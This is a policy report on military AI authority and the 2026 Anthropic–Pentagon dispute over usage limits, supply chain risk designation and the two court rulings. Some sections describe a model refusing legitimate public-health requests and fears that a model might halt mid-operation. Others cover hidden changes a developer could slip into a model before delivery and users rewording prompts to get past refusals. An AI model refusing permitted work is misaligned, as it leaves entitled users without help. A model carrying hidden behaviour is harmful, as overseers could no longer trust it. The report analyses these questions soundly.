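The State Department wanted a larger role, and in 2022 the Biden administration negotiated changes to NSPM-13. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argued in CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* that the Pentagon focused on speed and neglected other concerns, including diplomatic risk. Other former officials thought hearing from more departments was worth some delay.

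Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, wanted to keep the memorandum unchanged. He argued in a statement published by WisPolitics that it balanced delegation and accountability well and helped deter Russia.

The Pentagon got most of what it wanted. According to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*, the revision sent to Biden that November kept key parts of the 2018 delegation. In return, the White House would receive details of planned operations well in advance, and agencies could raise concerns through a "documented dispute resolution process." These changes did not alter who approved most operations, but they made it harder for the Pentagon to overrule another department without leaving a record.

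According to the same report, cyber operations often pass through privately owned equipment in other countries, and the original NSPM-13 slowed operations down by largely preventing the State Department from informing those countries. Leaving out a department can save time during approval but lose time later if the department's help is needed to carry out the plan.

The second Trump administration planned to revisit who can launch cyber operations, according to Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*.

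### Private companies and the August 2026 memorandum

On 12 August 2026 Trump extended delegation to operations by private companies. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) lets vetted American companies propose operations against foreign criminal groups and carry them out under government control. Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every proposal and give written approval before a company acts.

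The directors may not approve operations likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. This list is narrower than the one in PPD-20, under which an operation that caused serious economic or diplomatic damage would have needed Obama's personal approval. Under the new programme, the two directors could approve such an operation if it did not amount to a use of force. The programme also assumes that a foreign group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. If that assumption is wrong, a company could attack part of a foreign state without any senior official having decided to do so.

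In *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), the law firm Wiley compares the approval process with the one in NSPM-13. It notes that companies may act only with the government's express approval, and advises them to keep records of that approval for each operation. The directors must report on the programme every year, but only to two White House officials. Some of the rules on choosing targets are in a classified annex.

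### How the rules became public

Most of these documents reached the public through leaks or lawsuits.

| Document | Issued | How the public learned of its contents |
|---|---|---|
| PPD-20 | October 2012 | A leak in June 2013 |
| Obama's strike guidance | May 2013 | A summary the same month; a redacted text in August 2016, after a lawsuit |
| Trump's strike rules | 2017 | A redacted text in 2021, after two lawsuits |
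| NSPM-13 | August 2018 | Officials' descriptions; the text was still secret in 2022 |
| Biden's strike memorandum | October 2022 | A redacted text in mid-2023 |
| Hegseth's directive | February 2025 | Anonymous officials, whose account Hegseth confirmed in one word, "Correct" |

EPIC (2013) requested PPD-20 soon after Obama signed it, but the National Security Agency refused to release it. The Guardian then published a copy leaked by Edward Snowden, a former agency contractor. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued to obtain Trump's strike rules in December 2017. The government refused to admit the rules existed until a court ruled against it in September 2020, and the Biden administration eventually released them.

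The Intercept's *White House finally releases its playbook for killing and capturing terror suspects* (2016) found that Obama's published guidance described the procedure in detail but left one of the most important questions unanswered, because it revealed nothing new about the intelligence needed to justify killing someone.

Congress also had trouble getting access to NSPM-13. In February 2019, the leaders of both parties on the House Armed Services Committee wrote to Trump asking to see it. Months later they still did not have it, so Congress added a requirement to provide it to the annual defence act, which Trump signed that December. Langevin said the documents took more than 17 months to arrive (MeriTalk's *Congress receives long awaited memorandum from White House on cyber policy*). However, an administration official claimed in Input's *The White House is broadening the country's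 use of cyber weaponry* that Congress had been offered access: "No one took us up on it".

The administration withheld the memorandum for more than a year. After reading it in early 2020, Langevin, one of the administration's main critics, said he was more confident that it contained the necessary checks.

### Does approval in Washington restrain force?

People who favour approval in Washington argue that commanders cannot see all the effects of an operation. The United States might lose an ally over a drone strike, or a cyberattack might expose an intelligence source. Their opponents reply that targets can move before a committee decides, and that senior officials who debate individual names are doing a commander's job instead of setting strategy.

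There is stronger evidence that centralised approval slows decisions than that it limits the use of force. Several officials found the process slow, and even some who wanted wider review accepted that it could cause delay. Sending decisions to the President limits force only if the President wants to limit it. Strikes increased in early 2017 without any new written policy, and in 2025 Trump personally ordered several campaigns.

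Interagency review can still help under an aggressive president because it lets other officials object. Under Obama's guidance, one dissenting Principal could send a disputed name to the President. If Lin's sources are right, the State Department lost a similar power over delegated cyber operations in 2018. The 2022 revision shows that an administration can restore some of that power without moving every approval back to the White House.

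Lin thinks neither the White House nor the Pentagon needs to approve every cyber operation. Most have small effects and do not need a president's attention, but an operation that might disrupt an enemy's control of its nuclear weapons should always need the President's approval. He wants the government to publish more detail on which operations need that approval and which do not. This is sensible, but someone still has to predict an operation's effects, and that person should not work only for the organisation that wants to carry it out.

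Delegation also makes prompt reporting more important, because senior officials are less able to catch mistakes beforehand. Obama and Biden required a first report within 48 hours of a strike. Trump's 2017 rules, which also loosened control before strikes, allowed 14 days after the end of an operation or a whole campaign, so a long campaign could continue for months before a report was due.

AI makes it even less practical for senior officials to review each target. Presidents wrote the drone rules for occasional strikes on terrorists, but with Maven's help American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, too many for any committee to study a profile of each one. At that pace, senior officials can approve only categories of target, as Trump's 2017 rules let them do, and a badly defined category could lead to hundreds of strikes before the first report reached Washington.

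## What a developer can still decide after delivery

Officials can rewrite a directive without asking the model's developer, but the developer may still influence what the model does. It can write limits into the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, put filters around it, control updates, send engineers to work with the customer, or withdraw the service.

A user who asks for something the contract bans will still get an answer unless the model refuses or a filter blocks the request. A developer's power after delivery depends largely on where the model runs. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can change the filters or cut off access, but on a customer's classified network it may not even see what users ask.

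| Lever | How it works | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy and contract terms | The customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes | The developer cannot see how the customer uses the model, or the contract allows any lawful use |
| Refusals | Training makes the model decline some requests | A user rewords the request, or the developer trains a version that refuses less |
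| Filters | Separate software checks requests and answers, and can block them | The customer runs the filters or can have them changed |
| Updates | The developer trains a new version that behaves differently | The customer rejects the new version and keeps the old one |
| Staff at the customer's site | Engineers help to build applications and can raise concerns | The customer ends their access |
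| Withdrawal | The developer ends the contract or cuts off access | The customer has a working copy of the model |

### Anthropic's control over Claude Gov

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a family of models Anthropic built for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over its designation as a supply chain risk, describes the control the company kept. The government did not dispute these facts.

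Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude with training, filters that detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and a usage policy. Claude Gov's much weaker filter records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything or change how the model behaves, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

The usage policy was also looser. By January 2026, the version that covered Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic could not enforce these bans by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used the model, so it would probably have learned of a breach only if someone told it.

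According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its other lawsuit, the company also trained Claude Gov to handle classified material, which commercial versions of Claude may refuse to work with. Anthropic added that it can influence how its models work for the Pentagon only before the Pentagon deploys them.

### Could Claude stop in the middle of an operation?

In a speech on 3 March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, described dozens of restrictions in AI contracts for commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America, according to Stone's report for Reuters. He said the terms barred users from planning an operation that might lead to "kinetics", meaning explosions, and that if an operator broke them, the model could in theory "just stop in the middle of an operation." Michael did not name the supplier, but Claude was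 the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified systems when he reviewed the contracts.

Michael's claim about the contracts may be partly right. Anthropic agreed during negotiations to drop most of its restrictions, so the earlier terms must have included more restrictions than the two it insisted on keeping. But a general ban on planning strikes is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Reuters noted reports that the military had used Claude to help plan the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In a memo dated the day before his speech, Michael complained that Anthropic had questioned a use in military systems that its terms "clearly permitted". The terms may have differed between commands, but outsiders have seen too few of them to check.

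His claim about the software has less support. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told the court that the company has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff cannot log in to a military system to change a model, according to AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). A deployed Claude model also stays the same until someone replaces it. By August the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access.

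The government still argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery. The main protection is the testing that cloud providers and the Pentagon do before approving each new Claude model. They give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. These tests should catch a model that often refuses legitimate requests, but they could miss a change that appears only in rare circumstances. Any developer's model carries that risk, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

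The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic wanted a say during operations. In a court declaration, Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the administration, that Michael asked whether Anthropic would help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States, and that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic. A company spokesman called this "patently false" and said every draft contract had allowed missile defence.

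Without a record of the meeting, it is difficult to know who is right. An exception written into the contract beforehand would not have given Anthropic a real power of approval, but one that required a phone call would have, because a missile could arrive before anyone answered. On 4 March Anthropic offered a clause stating that it had no right to "control or veto" the Department's lawful operational decisions. The court found no evidence that the company had sought to restrict those decisions beyond its usage policy.

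### When the model itself refuses

Claude could more plausibly interrupt an operation if its training led it to refuse a request. This could happen without anyone at Anthropic deciding to stop the operation or even knowing about the refusal. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official complained that the Pentagon could not work with a model that might unexpectedly block certain applications.

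The best-documented case of such refusals came in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A request about a dangerous pathogen that would look alarming from a member of the public may be routine for a public health agency. After learning of the problem, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's work. The government's lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly, but the court found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or carelessly.

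The Pentagon has tried to limit refusals through the contract. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates" in documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. OpenAI said that the clause came from an early draft, that the company had rejected the wording and that the final contract does not include it. The Pentagon also denied that the two sides had agreed to it.

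It is unclear whether the document is the signed version. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was labeled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Either way, the clause shows what the Pentagon wanted. If a developer accepted it, a refusal the company had trained into the model for safety could count as poor performance under the contract.

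### Updates, engineers and withdrawal of service

On the classified networks where the Pentagon used Claude, Anthropic could update the model only with approval from the government and the cloud provider, Amazon Web Services. The developer decides how a new version behaves, but the customer can refuse to install it, which protects the Pentagon from unwanted changes. Anthropic could still stop supplying new versions, and because AI advances quickly, a model without updates could fall behind its competitors within months.

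Developers' engineers also influence how the military uses AI. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) examined more than 400 pages of paperwork, much of it redacted, from contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, and all four provided for the company and the military to share information with each other. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and war at Cambridge, told Biddle that the terms had engineers "working in lockstep" with the Department.

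Engineers who work with military users can see problems their employer would otherwise miss and suggest safer designs. However, Anthropic told the appeals court that its cleared engineers can access a deployed model only if the Department grants them access, and that they work under the Department's supervision. Secrecy rules also limit what these engineers can tell colleagues without clearance.

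A developer can't enforce a ban on particular uses if it isn't allowed to ask how a customer used its system, but a developer that asks may come under suspicion. Michael told Pirate Wires that a senior Anthropic executive had asked someone at Palantir how the military used Claude in the Maduro raid. "So they were trying to get classified information," he said. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners beyond routine technical matters.

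A developer's most drastic option is to withdraw service, but if it has placed a copy of its model on the customer's network, it can only end the contract and rely on the customer to stop using the model. Refusing a project at the start is more reliable, because the customer never receives a copy. Google withdrew in February, after an internal ethics review, from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware.

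### The agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. xAI had agreed to terms a few days earlier, and Google followed in late April. All three agreements let the Pentagon use the models for any lawful purpose, but they appear to leave the companies with different amounts of control.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
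|---|---|---|---|
| Limits named | Domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, with qualifications | Domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" | None made public |
| Where the model runs | In the cloud only | On classified networks | On classified systems |
| Who controls the safety filters | OpenAI | Google must help to change them when the government asks | Not public |
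| Source of the terms | Extracts published by OpenAI | Press reports on a classified contract | A defence official's confirmation of the deal |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is the most detailed public account of any of the three. OpenAI says it runs and updates the filters, keeps cleared staff involved, and could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Other developers, it says, removed safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies, which is a fair description of Claude Gov's weak filter. If OpenAI's arrangement works as described, it would give the company much more control than Anthropic had.

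The contract's limits are weaker than OpenAI's summary of them. OpenAI says nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract forbids this only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, the clause may prohibit very little.

OpenAI argues that its limits would survive a change in the law or in Pentagon policy, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The published text only partly supports this. It cites a dated version of Directive 3000.09 for testing requirements, but the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, so the Pentagon could argue that this clause follows whatever policy is in force.

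OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons need a model on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. Such an agreement would prevent a missile from carrying an OpenAI model, but it would not necessarily stop a model in a data centre from assigning targets to drones that remain in contact with it. OpenAI's filters might detect requests to assign targets, but they would be less likely to catch a request to rank vehicles, because the danger depends on how someone uses the list.

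On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. It said the Department had also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. The new clause is more specific than the original, but it covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. It would not clearly cover one of Anthropic's concerns, that an AI system might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

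Google kept less control, judging by the reported terms. CGTN (2026), citing The Information, quoted a clause under which the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight. "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the clause leaves open how much oversight is appropriate. The contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google must help change its filters on request, so it cannot rely on them to enforce a limit that the government opposes.

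The public knows least about xAI's agreement. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that the company had accepted the standard Anthropic refused. In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked the Pentagon for a copy of the agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI’s Grok Poses Serious Risks to Military, Warren Tells Hegseth* (2026).

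The Pentagon's treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic looks inconsistent. It accused Anthropic of being able to interfere with a model that the company could not reach, yet signed an agreement with OpenAI under which, by OpenAI's account, the company runs the filters itself. The Pentagon may have treated them differently because OpenAI accepted the words "all lawful purposes". But OpenAI's control of the filters may conflict with NSPM-11's later clause on what suppliers are able to block or degrade.

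On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. It later added Oracle. Two of the seven, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI, focus on open models. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that customers can inspect and modify such models. A customer with its own copy can retrain it to refuse less and run it without the developer's filters. The developer then has little control beyond the licence terms.

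### Whose instructions the model follows

Developers also publish rules on how a model should weigh instructions from different people. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude generally gives most trust to Anthropic, then to "operators", who build products with Claude, and then to users. The order is not strict, because users keep some protections that operators cannot remove. OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's own rules first, then instructions from customers who build applications, whom it calls "developers", and then instructions from users. The companies train their models to follow these rules, so the rankings can affect an answer even if no contract mentions them.

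Neither ranking matches a military chain of command. In a system like Maven, the operator would be the integrator or government office that writes the system prompt, and anyone who types a request would be a user. A general's typed request could therefore carry less weight than a system prompt that a contractor's engineer wrote months earlier. For a commander's orders to take priority, someone has to put them in the system prompt or restrict what users can ask.

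It is unclear how far these rules apply to government versions. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainline models for general access and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Claude Gov may be one of these. OpenAI says it does not give the Pentagon models without safety training, but the contract language it has published does not mention the Model Spec. Vincent reported that officials in September described early deployments of frontier models tuned for the military. That tuning could change how a model ranks instructions. The Pentagon could settle this by asking suppliers for the rules that apply to the version it buys.

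### Dependence on a few suppliers

A state that relies on one supplier loses some freedom of action, because the supplier can refuse a contract, raise its prices or go out of business. According to Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, defence leaders realised that Anthropic had become indispensable and that they might lose access to its models. A senior official admitted to Axios in February that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* cites a Reuters finding from the spring that some Pentagon staff and contractors did not want to give up Claude.

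Hegseth told senators that Anthropic's terms were like "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at", according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*.

The Pentagon has responded by signing up more suppliers. It said the May agreements would help it avoid "vendor lock", meaning dependence on a company it cannot easily replace. Newer suppliers told Reuters that the military was now bringing them onto classified systems in less than three months, down from 18 months or more. On 31 August officials announced that ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

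Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one withdraws, but it also makes it harder for any one company to insist on limits, since a competitor can take the work without those limits. In her July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Warren (2026) wrote that the Department appeared to be using talks with other suppliers to press Anthropic into dropping its restrictions. She argued that allowing all lawful uses risks serious violations of civil liberties, partly because the Department already buys large sets of personal data on Americans.

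Anthropic answers the dependence argument by saying that a supplier knows best where its product fails. In an email to Michael on 15 January, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Hegseth's comparison with Boeing leaves out that an aircraft maker, though it does not choose targets, tells pilots how fast the plane can fly before the wings fail.

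This reply supports Anthropic's limit on weapons better than its limit on surveillance. Whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer is a technical question, and Anthropic has useful evidence because it trained the model. Its case on surveillance rests partly on reliability, but also on its view that existing law does not cover what AI makes possible. Anthropic may be right about the law, but knowing how a model works does not give a company special authority to decide what the law should allow. Anthropic also said that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so reliability was not its only reason.

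Even on weapons, the developer does not know everything relevant. The Pentagon can test a model on classified tasks that the company never sees, and a company that wants to sell its model has a reason to play down its faults. A developer could disclose test results and known failures before delivery without having any power to stop an operation. If the Pentagon then agreed to a limit because the model was unreliable, the two sides could set a date to retest it, since a later version might be reliable enough not to need the limit.

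## The Anthropic dispute and the two court rulings

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over two clauses in a contract. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon wanted no limits beyond those set by law. The government's response led to two federal court rulings with opposite results, one on 27 August 2026 and the other on 25 September.

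### From a contract to a deadline

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy already contained the two bans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not treat them as a security problem at the time. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

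That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Emil Michael and Anthropic's Dario Amodei traded emails and draft clauses from December until early March.

The argument became public during the negotiations. In January, the same month Hegseth issued his order on "any lawful use" terms, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, including by democracies.

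Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable and said nothing about the model being unsafe. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

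The judge in the California case later found these threats inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable. They are not completely incompatible, since the Pentagon could need a product and still distrust the company that controls it.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said some uses were beyond what today's AI can do safely and reliably.

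### The President's order and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though departments such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as payroll.

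Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced that the agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Anthropic estimated that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they remained in force.

A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it allows officials to exclude that product from contracts. Just Security describes the designation as a tailored power to override normal contracting rules to protect the military's most sensitive systems, and argues that Hegseth's statements went far beyond that power.

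Michael's four-page memorandum on the risk is dated 2 March, the first working day after the announcement. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notices under two different statutes on 4 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates this order to 6 March, but the California court dates it to 5 March.

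### The Pentagon's case

Unlike Anthropic's executives, officials who order the use of force have to answer for it to voters and Congress. If one of the company's limits prevented a lawful operation, officials would still take the blame for the result. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the Department, "not a tech company", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

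The Pentagon also worried about uncertainty in combat. Neither "mass surveillance" nor "fully autonomous" has a precise boundary, and officers planning an operation may not have time to work out whether a task crosses it. The limits might also grow. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer similarly stressed that operations become uncertain when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over its lawful military uses. Thayer is a senior fellow at the conservative America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government.

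Other contractors build Claude into products the Pentagon buys, so ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from those products. The government therefore argued that it needed a power that also covered subcontractors.

The argument about accountability is strong against a company that wants a say in individual operations, but weaker against a limit that the Pentagon can read before it buys. Officials who accept such a limit have made that decision themselves, and voters and Congress can hold them responsible for it.

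Michael has since described Anthropic's restrictions as broader. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. If he meant the terms Anthropic insisted on in February, he contradicted the court record, which shows only two remaining bans. He may have meant earlier or commercial terms, but Anthropic had already offered the Pentagon a contract without most of those restrictions.

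### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's first argument was that Claude was not reliable enough for these uses. Language models make mistakes that their developers cannot fully predict, and the risk increases when a model acts with little or no supervision. An analyst who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot has a chance to notice, but a weapon that acts on the same answer may kill someone before anyone can check it.

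Amodei also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not designed to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold location records, purchases and social media posts for millions of people but have too few analysts to combine them. A model could turn those records into a profile of each person without any change in the law, so a promise to use Claude lawfully would offer those people little protection.

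A seller can decline a buyer's terms. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong choice. Kelly Dunbar, the company's lawyer, told the appeals court that the government could simply stop doing business with Anthropic if it did not trust Claude.

But Claude was already part of Maven, and even Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to replace it. Because the military could not switch immediately, Anthropic's refusal gave the company some leverage, even though it had offered to help with the move.

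### Whether the limits amounted to a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. A veto would let the company stop a particular operation, but Anthropic's two bans ruled out whole categories of use in advance. The company also had no technical means of enforcing them on a model the Pentagon was already running. Michael claimed in his memorandum that Anthropic had also demanded an approval role in operations. He based this on the disputed December conversation about calling the company for exceptions.

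"Any lawful use" does not specify who interprets the law. In secret military operations, the executive's own lawyers usually do, because the people affected rarely know enough to sue. The clause therefore moves decisions about how the military may use the system from a company's managers to government lawyers. This has a democratic advantage, since the lawyers work for an elected President, but it also takes influence away from the company, one of the few parties outside the executive that had any.

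On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on the wording. The blogger thezvi reproduces the email in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*. The only change Michael still wanted was to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with", apparently in a clause on the bulk collection of data.

The difference matters most where no law covers an action. An official arguably acts in accordance with the law if nothing forbids the action, whereas "only as permitted under" suggests that some law must allow it. This was close to Anthropic's main concern about surveillance, which was that legislators had not yet dealt with what AI can do. Michael sent the email the day after Hegseth signed the determination.

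### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes, and Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, review decisions under one of them. Rita Lin, a federal district judge in San Francisco, heard the other case, which also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's post. She suspended all three measures on 26 March. Parloff (2026), who live-blogged the July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, called the designation unprecedented.

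The statute before Judge Lin was section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. Congress passed it in 2010 because it feared attacks on the Pentagon's networks through a global technology industry. The section defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a sensitive system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Judge Lin concluded that this covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, but not a supplier openly, even stubbornly, insisting on a contract term.

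The government argued that Anthropic's public hostility made the company more likely to sabotage a future model. Judge Lin found no evidence for this and noted that the government's explanation had changed. On 17 March Michael warned the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. Judge Lin also pointed to the government's interest in Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber abilities. News reports in the spring indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. According to Freedom Bunker, Michael has called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it can find and fix security flaws.

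Hegseth had also failed to follow the required procedure. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would be enough, and to tell Congress which alternatives he considered. He sent congressional committees six identical letters that discussed no alternatives. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Following the rule would have kept the risk assessment separate from the negotiation.

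The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

Judge Lin's most serious finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which violates the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can win if it proves it would have done the same without the speech. Judge Lin relied partly on Hegseth's post, which accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and attacked its ideology. Michael's memorandum also listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

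The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. There is some evidence for this, because Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term. But a contract dispute does not explain the scale of the response. There was no obvious security reason to take Claude away from a housing finance agency, or to stop contractors from using it for work unrelated to the military.

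Judge Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. Anthropic could then have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that the company could control a deployed model. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she emphasised that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

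In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It described the harm to Anthropic as mainly financial and did not want judges to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

This case concerned section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage an information technology product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product.

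The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, so it controls how Claude operates. When Claude declines a task, it denies the user that function. On this reading, Anthropic's good intentions make no difference, because the definition, Katsas wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

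Katsas noted that Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from doing some tasks that government users requested. He also cited the dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. In his view, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when needed (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). But the refusals described in Judge Lin's order involved a commercial version of Claude at a civilian health agency, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the overseas operation.

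Anthropic pointed out that it could not switch off a deployed model. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". This argument is better than Michael's original one because Anthropic does have this power. But the Pentagon could reject a version that refused too much and keep using the old one while it looked for another supplier.

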